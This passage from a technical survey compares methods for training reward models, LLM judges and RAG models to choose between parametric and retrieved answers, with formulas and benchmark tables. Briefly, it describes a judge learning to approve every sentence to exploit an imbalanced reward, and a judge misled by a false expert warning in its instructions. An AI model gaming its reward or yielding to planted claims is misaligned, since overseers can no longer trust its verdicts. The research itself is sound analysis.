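where $c$ rewards the judge for the right verdict on correctness and $f$ for the right verdict on faithfulness. Suppose each is 1 when the judge agrees with the annotators and 0 otherwise. For the E-Commerce Law sentence, the verdict "faithful but incorrect" earns 1.5, "unfaithful and incorrect" earns 1, and "faithful and correct" earns 0.5. The term $f$ pays the judge for recognizing whether a sentence follows the documents, so it gives no bonus to sentences that do.

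### How well the judge finds errors

Because most sentences are correct, a judge could look accurate by approving everything, so Ma and colleagues measured F1 on the incorrect sentences. The formula is the same as for the F1 on answers, but here precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags. They also measured how often each judge identified the worst answer to a query.

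| Judge | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Trained on the correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

These scores are low. About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so a judge that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of about 0.22. If the best judge's precision and recall were equal, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms and it would miss about two-thirds of the errors. The test set had about four answers per query, so random guessing would find the worst answer about 25% of the time if there were no ties.

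Most of the improvement came from judging sentences separately. The answer-level judge was at a disadvantage because its single score was applied to every sentence in the answer. Adding faithfulness labels raised F1 by 0.004, and adding written reasons raised it by another 0.015. With 214 test queries, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward made the judge worse on both measures than it was after the first stage of training, probably because the data is imbalanced. A judge that calls every sentence correct gets the full reward about 87% of the time, so training can push it towards approving everything. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the path from faithfulness to correctness is too short to leave much room for finding better reasoning, and that forcing the model to explore produces bad reasoning that happens to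 reach the right verdict.

F1 on incorrect sentences still fell during training with the faithfulness reward. It rose only when Ma and colleagues added a reward for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. The last row of the table includes this adjustment, so its gain over the row above comes at least as much from correcting the imbalance as from the formula $c + 0.5f$.

### Training an answering model with the judge

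A weak judge can still be useful for training if its errors partly average out. Ma and colleagues used the TRM to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer questions from search results. Since a very short answer can be correct but unhelpful, they also used a preference model, which compared each new answer with one that the TRM had rated fully correct. The combined reward gave the preference score twice the weight of the TRM's score.

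The evaluation used 94 difficult Tencent queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. GPT-4.1 judged each sentence. The table shows the number of answers with no incorrect sentences and the average share of correct sentences per answer.

| Reward used in training | Tencent, fully correct | Tencent, correct sentences | CRUD, fully correct | CRUD, correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
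| None | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| TRM only | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The TRM alone did little to improve the Tencent answers. On CRUD, it increased the number of fully correct answers from 66 to 84. The average share of correct sentences still fell slightly, because the 16 answers with errors averaged 34% correct sentences, compared with 73% for the untrained model's 34 flawed answers.

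The best evidence for the TRM comes from comparing the combined reward with the preference-only reward. Adding the TRM produced six more fully correct answers on Tencent and ten more on CRUD, and raised the share of correct sentences on both. The combined reward also made the answers more useful than the untrained model's. GPT-4.1 preferred the new answer 43 times and the old one 20 times on Tencent, and 85 times against 3 on CRUD. However, the test sets are small, and the results depend on another language model's judgement.

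### General reward models on retrieval tasks

Most reward models learn from general conversations, where the preferred answer is usually the more helpful or better written one. *RAG-RewardBench*, by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), was the first benchmark to test them on retrieval. It contains 1,485 preference pairs, with answers from 24 language models and documents from six search systems. Four commercial models rated the answers, and their ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.84.

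Of the 45 reward models tested, the best chose the preferred answer 78.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the time, leading reward models scored above 90% on general tests. When seven reward models each picked the best of 32 answers to questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the ones with higher scores on the benchmark's multi-hop pairs tended to improve the answers more, with an average correlation of 0.80.

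One part of the benchmark tests knowledge conflicts. GPT-4o wrote documents containing false claims, and the preferred answer in each pair was the true one, even though it contradicted a document. The model with the highest overall score on the benchmark got 83.2% of these pairs right, and GPT-4o got 72.3%. Some smaller reward models did no better than chance.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs that test four qualities. A good judge should prefer an answer to a refusal when the documents contain the answer, and a refusal when they don't. It should also prefer answers that are faithful, complete and concise. An answer is faithful if the documents support every factual claim in it, so a true statement from memory counts against an answer if the documents don't support it.

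OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3%, the highest of the 18 models tested. Guessing would score only 25%, because a judge that compares two answers side by side has to pick the right one in both orders. A reward model that scores each answer separately would get 50% by guessing, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGferee* that a small amount of suitable training data helps a lot. They made 4,000 training pairs from web search questions. In each pair, the preferred answer addressed the question and agreed with the documents, while the rejected one either didn't address the question or made unsupported claims. For some questions, they removed documents needed for the answer and preferred a response that acknowledged the missing information.

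Coman and colleagues' 24-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The best general reward model of the same scoring type, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%. The largest improvement was on unanswerable questions, where the new model preferred the refusal 81.6% of the time and the general model 23.2%. When they trained their model on the same pairs without the documents, it scored 56.9% overall, so it needed the documents to learn the task. The general model was still slightly better at judging the completeness of summaries.

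In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made 1,220 pairs from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Ministral-8B, an open model, initially chose the preferred answer 59.3% of the time. Training on general and legal pairs raised this to only 66.0%, partly because refusals are much shorter than answers and a reward model can learn to choose by length. Rewriting answers in the training pairs to similar lengths raised the result to 84.9%.

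They include correctness as a criterion because an answer can follow the retrieved passages and still be legally wrong. But they compare faithfulness first and use correctness only to break ties, so a faithful wrong answer ranks above an unfaithful correct one. The table shows how these datasets treat an answer that repeats a document's mistake, and how accurate models are with and without training for retrieval.

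| Dataset | When a document is wrong, the better answer is | General model | Trained for retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-RewardBench, conflict pairs | the true one | 83.2% | not tested |
| RAG-Reward | the one that follows the document | 75.9% | 84.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | the one that follows the document | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Franzone and colleagues' legal pairs | the one that follows the document | 59.3% | 84.9% |

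High scores on the last three therefore do not show that a reward model can choose well between a parametric and a retrieved answer. A model could do well on all three and still score "Australia" above "New Zealand".

### When the judge relies on its own memory

Judging correctness requires knowledge from outside the documents, which a language model judge can draw most readily from its own weights. If the judge has learned the same false or outdated facts as the answering model, it may favour the parametric answer in the very cases where that answer is wrong.

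Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found signs of this problem in GPT-4o. They asked it whether answers matched a reference answer and compared its verdicts with human ones on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.90 between the annotators themselves.

In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The supplied passage agreed but recommended motor oil and sandpaper, and the model's answer repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check the answer against the reference.

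Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from a larger experiment in *Judging Against the Reference*. They tested 13 judges on four question sets, replacing the reference answers with false ones and asking the judges to mark answers solely by whether they matched the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random false ones. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference exactly.

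The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. Accuracy barely fell when the false reference matched the wrong answer the judge would have given. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on SciQ only from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

Newer models can do much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. This result weakens a suggestion by Sun, Bai and Dredze that the problem may get worse in stronger models. They based the suggestion on how GPT-5.2 answered questions when a passage contradicted its knowledge, and did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

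These experiments measure whether a judge follows a reference, and the references were usually false. A judge that relied on its own knowledge was therefore often factually correct, and doing so could also help it reject a mistaken document, an ability the TRM depends on. Relying on its own knowledge is harmful when that knowledge is wrong, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens in a choice between parametric and retrieved answers.

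### Giving the judge search or human labels

One reply to the objection is to let the judge look things up. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to call search tools before choosing between two long answers. The judge received a reward for each correct choice, plus a bonus if it had also used suitable tools. It reached 91.3% accuracy on their three test sets, which cover Wikipedia, scientific and medical questions. Claude Opus 4.1, which was prompted to use tools but not specially trained for the task, reached 63.2%. Another 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on the same pairs but without tools, reached 68.0%, which suggests that search made a large difference.

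However, the result is limited by how Hu and colleagues made their 27,000 training pairs. A language model wrote one answer with a reference document and another without it, and they always labelled the answer written with the document as better. They built their test sets in the same way. Neither set included a case where the answer from memory was right and the one based on a document was wrong, so the judge could score well by recognizing which answer had used a document. On two outside benchmarks, it averaged 78.5%, about the same as the best rival's 78.1%.

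Access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked whether an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but it still failed the agent when its instructions included a false warning attributed to an expert, scoring the agent 0.70 instead of 0.99.

The other approach is to train the judge on human labels. The annotators who labelled the TRM's data could search the web, so their verdicts could contradict both the retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge. Such labels can teach a judge when not to rely on a document, but they cannot supply every fact it will need later. When the TRM approved the calorie figure for ham sausage, its stated reason was that the figure matched common knowledge. It would have no way to check a figure that had changed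 since its training. Human labels are also expensive, as two people had to consider each of the 93,322 sentences.

For questions with a known answer, a system can avoid both problems during training by comparing the parametric and retrieved answers with the reference. A simple rule such as exact match can do this without knowledge of the subject.

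## Preference pairs made from the two answers

Comparing the two answers with a reference answer shows which one was right, and training on many such comparisons can teach a single model to make the choice. The trained model reads the question and the retrieved documents and writes one answer. It doesn't have to write a parametric answer first or use a separate chooser, so it takes no longer to run than ordinary RAG. TrustMargin, in contrast, took more than four times as long as writing the retrieved answer alone.

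### Keeping only the conflicts

To make a preference pair, the model answers a question once without documents and once with them. A program checks both answers against the reference and keeps the question only if exactly one of them is right. Yan and colleagues, who call their method Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO), write this condition as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(y_p) + \mathrm{Acc}(y_r) = 1$$

where $y_p$ is the parametric answer, $y_r$ is the retrieved answer, and Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answer becomes the preferred one. For the Fellowship question, "New Zealand" from the model's weights would be preferred to "South Africa" from the Tolkien biography. If the model had said "Australia" on its own and found "New Zealand" in Jackson's biography, the retrieved answer would be the preferred one.

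The filter discards most questions. In the Wikipedia experiment with Qwen3-8B described earlier, exactly one of the two answers was right on 27.9% of the questions, and it was the parametric answer in 47% of those cases. With the small pools of passages, 37.4% of the questions would pass the filter, but the parametric answer would be right on only 10% of those. A model could then satisfy 90% of the pairs by always following the documents. Training data made with a very good search system therefore contains few examples where the model should ignore the search results.

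For pairs in which the retrieved answer wins, Yan and colleagues also require the reference answer to appear somewhere in the documents, which makes it more likely that the model found it there.

### Three arguments against ordinary DPO

Yan and colleagues argue that standard DPO does not suit pairs like these. Their arguments are worth testing one at a time, because RPO's own loss shares some of the features they object to.

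They begin with the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model. When the input includes documents, the reference model already tends to follow them. If the parametric answer is right, training has to move the model far from the reference model, which the penalty discourages.

The penalty does pull in that direction, but it need not prevent the model from changing its answer. Suppose the reference model, given the Tolkien biography, assigns "South Africa" a probability of 0.8 and "New Zealand" 0.1. The formula linking rewards to probabilities implies that the best model under the penalty will favour "New Zealand" once its reward exceeds that of "South Africa" by more than $\beta \log 8$. The researchers choose $\beta$, which sets the strength of the pull. The required difference is only 0.21 when $\beta = 0.1$, but 2.08 when $\beta = 1$. In RPO the reference model has also already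 had some training on conflicts, which should weaken its preference for the documents.

Another argument concerns DPO's sum $Z$, which cancels only if both answers have the same input. The parametric answer came from the question $x$ alone, while the retrieved answer came from the question with documents $D$, so subtracting one reward from the other leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x, D)$$

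which nobody can calculate in practice. The algebra is right, but the problem arises only if training scores each answer with the input that produced it. The finished model will always see the documents, so it makes sense to score both answers with the documents in the input. Both rewards then contain $Z(x, D)$, which cancels as usual. RPO's loss does exactly this.

Yan and colleagues object to that solution too. Scoring the parametric answer with the documents present treats it as if the model wrote it after reading them, though it may be a very unlikely answer to that input. They assume that training can change each answer's log-probability by at most a small $\epsilon$, so a wrong answer that starts more than $2\epsilon$ ahead stays ahead. For example, suppose the wrong answer, "South Africa", has a log-probability of −0.3 and the right one, "New Zealand", has −4.3. If training can move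 each by at most 1.5, the gap can shrink only from 4.0 to 1.0, and the model still answers "South Africa".

The starting gap is plausible, since the conflict experiments described earlier found that models often repeat what a false document says. The fixed limit is harder to justify. DPO's penalty discourages large changes but doesn't set a maximum, and its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps and what the model learns has to carry over to new questions, so some of the bias could remain. But RPO also scores the parametric answer with documents in the input, so it starts with the same gap.

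### The retrieval term

The main difference between RPO and DPO is an extra term for the documents. Yan and colleagues treat the documents as part of what the system produces, along with the answer. The reward then becomes

$$r(x, y, D) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, D)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D \mid x)} + \beta \log Y(x)$$

Here $\pi(D \mid x)$ is the probability the language model assigns to the text of the documents after reading the question. $Y(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and documents. It depends only on the question, so it cancels even if one answer came with documents and the other without.

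The loss they use for training is

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(m_w - m_l) + s\,\frac{\beta}{|D|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D \mid x)}\right)$$

The terms $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the same as in DPO, with the documents included in the input for both answers. The sign $s$ is +1 when the retrieved answer is right and −1 when the parametric answer is right. Training therefore raises the documents' probability given the question if they led to a correct answer, and lowers it if they led to a wrong one. Yan and colleagues regard this probability as an implicit measure of relevance.

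Dividing by $|D|$, the number of tokens in the documents, stops long documents from dominating the loss. In the earlier DPO example, doubling the probability of "New Zealand" and halving that of "South Africa" reduced the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. If training also made each token of a 500-token document 2% less probable, the loss would fall to 0.275 without the division, mostly because of the document, but only to 0.625 with it. The retrieval term therefore has little effect on the loss unless training changes the documents' probabilities greatly.

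The loss does not strictly follow from the reward. If the model generated the parametric answer without documents, the answer's probability should be $\pi(y_p \mid x)$, but the loss uses $\pi(y_p \mid x, D)$. If the model generated both answers with the same documents, the document term would appear in both rewards and cancel. The retrieval term is better understood as a practical addition and judged by whether it helps.

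The signal is also crude for multi-hop questions because it treats all the documents as one block. In the Fellowship example, the search returned the Tolkien biography and a page about the film. The film page names Peter Jackson, which completes the first hop, but training would make both pages less probable because the final answer was wrong.

### Training and results

RPO trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model answers the training questions with and without documents, and the filter selects the conflicts. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, then teaches the model to answer these questions correctly with the documents present. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers the questions again, the filter selects a new set of conflicts, and training continues with the RPO loss. The new pairs matter because the fine-tuned model no longer makes all the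 same mistakes.

All the training questions came from Natural Questions. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The 1,399 PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, and RGB is a benchmark built from recent news.

| Method | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, no training | 48.8% | 22.0% | 52.5% | 91.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 36.0% | 54.3% | 94.6% |
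| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 53.6% | 43.5% | 51.7% | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then RPO | 55.8% | 45.3% | 57.6% | 97.3% |
| RPO without fine-tuning | 52.5% | 34.9% | 50.1% | 90.6% |

Ordinary DPO works better than the theoretical arguments suggest. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning and DPO together account for 21.5 of the 23.3 points gained over the untrained model. The retrieval term adds between 1.0 and 2.2 points on three of the question sets and 5.9 on TriviaQA, where DPO alone does worse than no training. On every set, leaving out the fine-tuning stage lowers scores more than leaving out the retrieval term.

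The clearest evidence for the retrieval term comes from a test on PopQA in which all the retrieved information was wrong. The model answered 18.6% of questions correctly without training, 19.5% after fine-tuning, 19.3% after DPO, and 23.5% after RPO. DPO therefore left the model relying heavily on bad documents, as Yan and colleagues predicted, but this does not confirm their explanation.

The filter has a less consistent effect. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on conflicts instead of unfiltered questions raised accuracy by 4.4 points on PopQA, 5.5 on TriviaQA and 14.6 on RGB, but lowered it by 2.2 on Natural Questions, the source of the training data. The model may learn more about that collection from unfiltered questions, but learn a skill from the conflicts that carries over to other collections.

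With Llama 2, RPO scored 57.6% on TriviaQA, below the 68.9% scored by Self-RAG, which has the model assess retrieved passages and its own answers. However, Self-RAG needs 2 to 11 model calls per question, while RPO needs one. With the newer Llama 3 8B, RPO led on all four datasets, scoring 65.4% on PopQA, 51.9% on Natural Questions, 74.4% on TriviaQA and 100% on RGB. Its lead over the next-best method on PopQA was 0.4 points, or about six questions.

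### Training the document filter as well

*RAG-DDR* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole system, in which one model decides whether to keep each retrieved document and another writes the answer. The answering model produces several responses, some with documents and some without. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on this pair, with the documents in the input for both responses.

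The final answer's score also trains the document filter. The document that leads to the best final answer becomes an example to keep, and the one that leads to the worst becomes an example to discard. A page that supplies only the first hop may get little credit, because the final answer also depends on another page.

With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 30.1% to 37.3% after one round of training. Training only the document filter gave 30.7%, while training only the answering model gave 36.9%. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing how the model used documents rather than which ones it received.

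### ClueAnchor and a third route to the answer

A model can have the right document and still miss the sentence that matters. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ClueAnchor*, therefore add a third response to the usual two. All three contain written reasoning followed by an answer:

- The internal path uses only the question.
- The external path uses the question and the retrieved documents.
- The clue-guided path also includes a clue, which is one or more sentences copied from the documents.

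To find the clue, the model is given the correct answer and extracts the sentences that support it. A check then keeps the clue only if it leads a model to the correct answer. For the Fellowship question, a useful clue would be the sentence in Jackson's biography that gives his birthplace. After training, the model has to answer without being given a clue.

Chen and colleagues compare each path's final answer with the reference. The highest-scoring path becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. They then train the model on the pair with DPO. They started with 100,000 questions, 20,000 from each of five collections. For Llama 3.1 8B, 33,632 of these produced usable pairs. The share of questions that did so ranged from 29% for SQuAD and 2WikiMultiHopQA to 47% for Natural Questions.

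The table shows average accuracy on ten question sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, no training | 36.2% | 31.3% |
| Documents, no training | 46.7% | 45.5% |
| RAG-DDR | 54.6% | 50.9% |
| ClueAnchor | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| ClueAnchor without the internal path | 50.8% | 52.3% |
| ClueAnchor without the external path | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| ClueAnchor without the clue-guided path | 57.7% | 53.7% |
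| ClueAnchor with the correct answer in place of the clue | 56.3% | 50.4% |

Clues add only about 0.7 points to ClueAnchor's score. Without them, it still beats RAG-DDR by about 3 points with both models, so most of its lead must have another cause, possibly the written reasoning. Removing the internal or external path lowers the score much more, especially with Llama. This supports the basic idea of training on both sources.

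The gains were larger on some multi-hop sets. With Llama, ClueAnchor scored 63.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 57.4% for RAG-DDR and 49.2% for the untrained model with documents. On MuSiQue, which has fewer shortcuts, it scored only 24.7%, compared with 20.8% and 15.1% for the other two, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on questions they could answer without documents. Adding documents reduced the untrained Llama's accuracy on these questions from 100% to 76.7%. After ClueAnchor training, its accuracy with documents was 90.0%.

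### GuarantRAG and a fixed preference for documents

The methods so far use the reference answer to choose which source is preferred. GuarantRAG, introduced in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead always uses the text of the retrieved documents as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

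They acknowledge that the rejected answer is sometimes correct. At this stage they train a separate evidence model to extract what the documents say, and they do not use its output as the final answer. The label is reasonable for that purpose because it trains faithfulness to the documents, but it gives the model no information about when the documents are wrong. On Natural Questions, 36.8% of the answers that Qwen3-14B gave without documents matched the reference, so a label like this can reject many correct answers.

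Two more terms in the loss discourage the evidence model from copying whole documents. One penalizes extracted answers that are longer than the language model's own answer, and the other rewards similarity between the extracted answer and the question.

GuarantRAG then combines the two answers while writing a third. Another language model splits the evidence answer into segments that each contain one fact. As the base model writes each token, the system finds the segment $s^*$ that is most similar to the current sentence and adds a vector representing it to the model's internal state:

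$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \gamma\, h(s^*)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the state from which the model would normally choose its next token, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the evidence affects it. This is meant to correct the facts in the model's own reasoning while keeping its structure.

However, similarity does not show which source is right. Suppose the model is writing "The director was born in" and the evidence answer contains the segment "Tolkien was born in what is now South Africa". The two are similar in form and subject, so the segment could push the model from the correct country to the wrong one. A segment from Jackson's biography would help the model through the same mechanism.

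With Qwen3-14B, the reported average score over five question sets and five measures of agreement with the reference was 75.8, compared with 62.8 for ordinary RAG and 72.5 for the best competing method. On HotpotQA, the reported share of matching answers rose from 30.6% to 43.9%. But in a separate experiment with the same model and question set, Zhao and colleagues report that exact match rose from 34.5% to 40.7%, a gain less than half as large.

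That second experiment also tested training and merging separately. Preference training alone raised exact match by 3.7 points, merging alone by 2.6, and the two together by 6.2. In another test, removing the control on evidence length lowered the average score by 7.4 points, twice as much as removing the preference training did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the evidence short.

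GuarantRAG also cut the hallucination rate from 30.4% to 13.2%, but this rate includes any claim that contradicts the retrieved documents or does not appear in them. If the search found only Tolkien's biography, the correct answer "New Zealand" would count as a hallucination. Because the labels also train the model to be faithful to the documents, a lower rate cannot show whether it has learned to choose the true answer.

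Zhao and colleagues tested the method with five irrelevant documents added to the five relevant ones, and it kept 90.3% of its original performance. Irrelevant documents are easier to handle than false ones, though, and the paper lists the method's assumption of good retrieval as a limitation.

### What different labels teach

The opposite fixed label has a similar weakness. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes DPO training on 1,834 questions, each with a misleading passage shown as an image. In every pair, the true answer was preferred and the answer in the image was rejected. Training made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less likely to follow misleading images overall. It reduced the model's reliance on images when the inputs were in one order, and increased its reliance on text when they were in the other. The model had partly learned to discount one kind of input instead of learning to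 recognize a false claim.

Preference labels can also reward how a response is produced. In *CoCoA* (2025), the preferred response sets out the model's own knowledge and the retrieved knowledge before combining them, while the rejected response comes from a single prompt. This trains the model to consult both sources, but it can do so and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The table shows which response each of the main methods prefers in a given case.

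| Method | Only the parametric answer is right | Only the retrieved answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Parametric answer | Retrieved answer | No pair |
| ClueAnchor | A path with the right answer | A path with the right answer | The clue-guided path, if it is right |
| GuarantRAG | Document text | Document text | Document text |

RPO and ClueAnchor train the model to choose based on correctness, if the pairs include enough cases of each kind. GuarantRAG trains it to follow the documents in all three cases.

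### Questions and reasoning that the labels miss

When both answers are wrong, RPO cannot produce a preference pair. In the Wikipedia experiment with Qwen3-8B, this was more common than a conflict that would have produced one. Training on conflicts therefore omits many of the hardest questions, and the model gets no example of admitting that neither source has the answer. Making pairs in which such an admission is the preferred response requires a different rule. Coman and colleagues included pairs of this kind in the data for their reward model.

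ClueAnchor can recover some of these questions, because the clue-guided path may succeed where the other two fail, but only if the documents contain a usable clue. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the trained Llama model was right on 28.8% of questions, only slightly better than RAG-DDR's 27.6%. When a passage did contain the answer, the trained model was right on 81.4% and RAG-DDR on 74.9%.

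Documents without the answer can still lower a model's accuracy after training. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions from Natural Questions for which the retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. The model answered 6.7% correctly without the documents and 2.9% with them. Two rounds of RAG-DDR training raised its accuracy with the documents to 5.6%, still below the 6.7% without them.

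The labels also don't reflect how the model reached the winning answer. A model might wrongly identify Jane Campion as the director of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, recall correctly that she was born in New Zealand, and give the right country. This is a spurious success, meaning a correct final answer reached through a wrong or unsupported step. If the retrieved answer is "South Africa", the filter will keep the pair, with the parametric answer as the preferred one. Training on short answers reinforces only "New Zealand", but training on ClueAnchor's longer responses also makes the false statement about Campion more probable, because DPO applies to the whole preferred response.

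RPO's check that the documents contain the reference answer does not solve this problem. A page about the film could mention New Zealand because it was filmed there. The retrieved answer "New Zealand" would then pass the check even though the page doesn't give the director's birthplace.

An example from Li and colleagues contains a similar error. The question is whose party conference speech included the line "the lady's not for turning", and the retrieved document dates Margaret Thatcher's speech to 1980. The response from the model trained with RAG-DDR names Thatcher but dates the speech to 1979. Li and colleagues count the response as correct, as would any rule that checks only for the name.

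The quality of the reasoning seems to affect what a model learns. When Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct answer in place of the clue, training on its responses led to lower average accuracy than leaving out the third path, by 1.4 points with Llama and 3.3 with Qwen. These responses should have scored well, since a model that can see the answer should have little trouble ending with it. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that the model could write the correct answer without working out how the documents led to it, and the response still counted as a good example under the final-answer reward.

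## Reinforcement learning on both answers

The preference pairs in the last section come from answers the model wrote before preference training began. Reinforcement learning has the model write new answers throughout training and rewards the correct ones. In principle, this could teach the model when to trust its documents and when to ignore them. But training can reward only the answers the model writes, and a model with documents in its input seldom writes the answer it would have given without them.

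### Why ordinary GRPO misses the parametric answer

Suppose the search returns Tolkien's biography and all four GRPO attempts at the Fellowship question give "South Africa". They all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The right answer may be in its weights, but none of the attempts used it.

Bigger groups help, but many will still lack the model's parametric answer if the model rarely gives it. If it gives that answer in 5% of attempts, 19% of groups of four and 56% of groups of 16 will contain it at least once. At 1%, the figures are 4% and 15%. Rates this low are realistic because most models in the earlier conflict experiments rarely resisted a false document placed directly before the question.

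Questions with good documents make the problem worse. Attempts that follow those documents earn the reward, so training makes the model more likely to follow documents and can make the parametric answer even rarer.

### The three branches of Knowledgeable-R1

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces a training method called Knowledgeable-R1. It has the model write answers without documents and then adds those answers to the comparison. Each question goes through three branches:

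- In the question-only branch, the model answers from the question alone.
- In the document branch, it answers from the question and the retrieved documents.
- The re-scored branch produces no new text. It takes the answers from the question-only branch and computes how probable each of their tokens would be with the documents in the input. Training then raises or lowers those probabilities.

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The method turns these rewards into two kinds of advantage, both with the usual GRPO formula. A local advantage compares an attempt with the others in its own branch. A global advantage compares it with a joint pool of the document-based and re-scored attempts, which share the same input. The branches use them as follows:

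$$A_{\mathrm{question}} = A^{\mathrm{local}}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{document}} = A^{\mathrm{local}} + A^{\mathrm{global}}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{rescored}} = A^{\mathrm{global}}$$

Suppose the four document-based attempts at the Fellowship question all give "South Africa", while three of the four attempts without documents give "New Zealand" and one gives "Australia". The joint pool then holds three successes and five failures, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

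| Branch | Rewards | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Documents | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | −0.77 |
| Re-scored with documents | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Ordinary GRPO on the document-based attempts would have taught the model nothing from this question. Training on the joint pool makes "South Africa" less probable and "New Zealand" more probable when the input includes Tolkien's biography.

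The document branch gets both kinds of advantage so that the model still prefers documents when the sources do equally well. If three of four attempts were right in each branch, a correct document-based attempt would have an advantage of 1.15, compared with 0.58 for a correct re-scored one. The developers' reason for this preference is that documents are often more up to date than a model's weights.

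The re-scored branch departs from ordinary practice because its answers were generated without the documents in the model's input. A strict correction for this mismatch would give most of them very little weight, since the model would rarely write them after reading the documents. Knowledgeable-R1 makes no such correction, so a rare answer can have a large effect.

### The reduced penalty

In most training data the documents help, so the parametric answers lose the comparison on average. Penalizing every failure in full would teach the model to suppress them. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore multiplies the negative advantages in the re-scored branch by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. It sets the factor for each batch of questions:

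$$\beta = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{S_{\mathrm{document}} - S_{+}}{S_{-}},\ 0.01,\ 1\right)$$

$S_{\mathrm{document}}$ is the sum of the advantages in the document branch. $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ are the sums of the positive and negative advantages in the re-scored branch. "Clip" means setting any value outside the limits to the nearest limit.

The local advantages in a branch add up to zero, and so do the global advantages in a pool, so the fraction simplifies to $2S_{+}/|S_{-}| - 1$. Failed parametric answers get the full penalty if the re-scored branch gains at least as much advantage as it loses, and only a hundredth of it if the gains are half the losses or less. In the Fellowship example, the full penalty applies. If instead all four document-based attempts had been right and all four parametric ones wrong, each parametric failure would have an advantage of −1, which the factor would reduce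 to −0.01.

After training, the model reads the question and documents and writes one answer, as in ordinary RAG. Each pass through the training data took 24% longer than with ordinary GRPO.

### Results with good and bad documents

The developers tested five kinds of documents: correct, wrong, self-contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant. For the first three they used ConFiQA, a benchmark in which some passages contain invented facts. The irrelevant documents accompanied questions from a Chinese pharmacists' examination, and the partly relevant ones came from the three multi-hop datasets described earlier. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The developers trained the fine-tuned and GRPO models on the same data as Knowledgeable-R1.

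| Documents and questions | No documents, no training | Documents, no training | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
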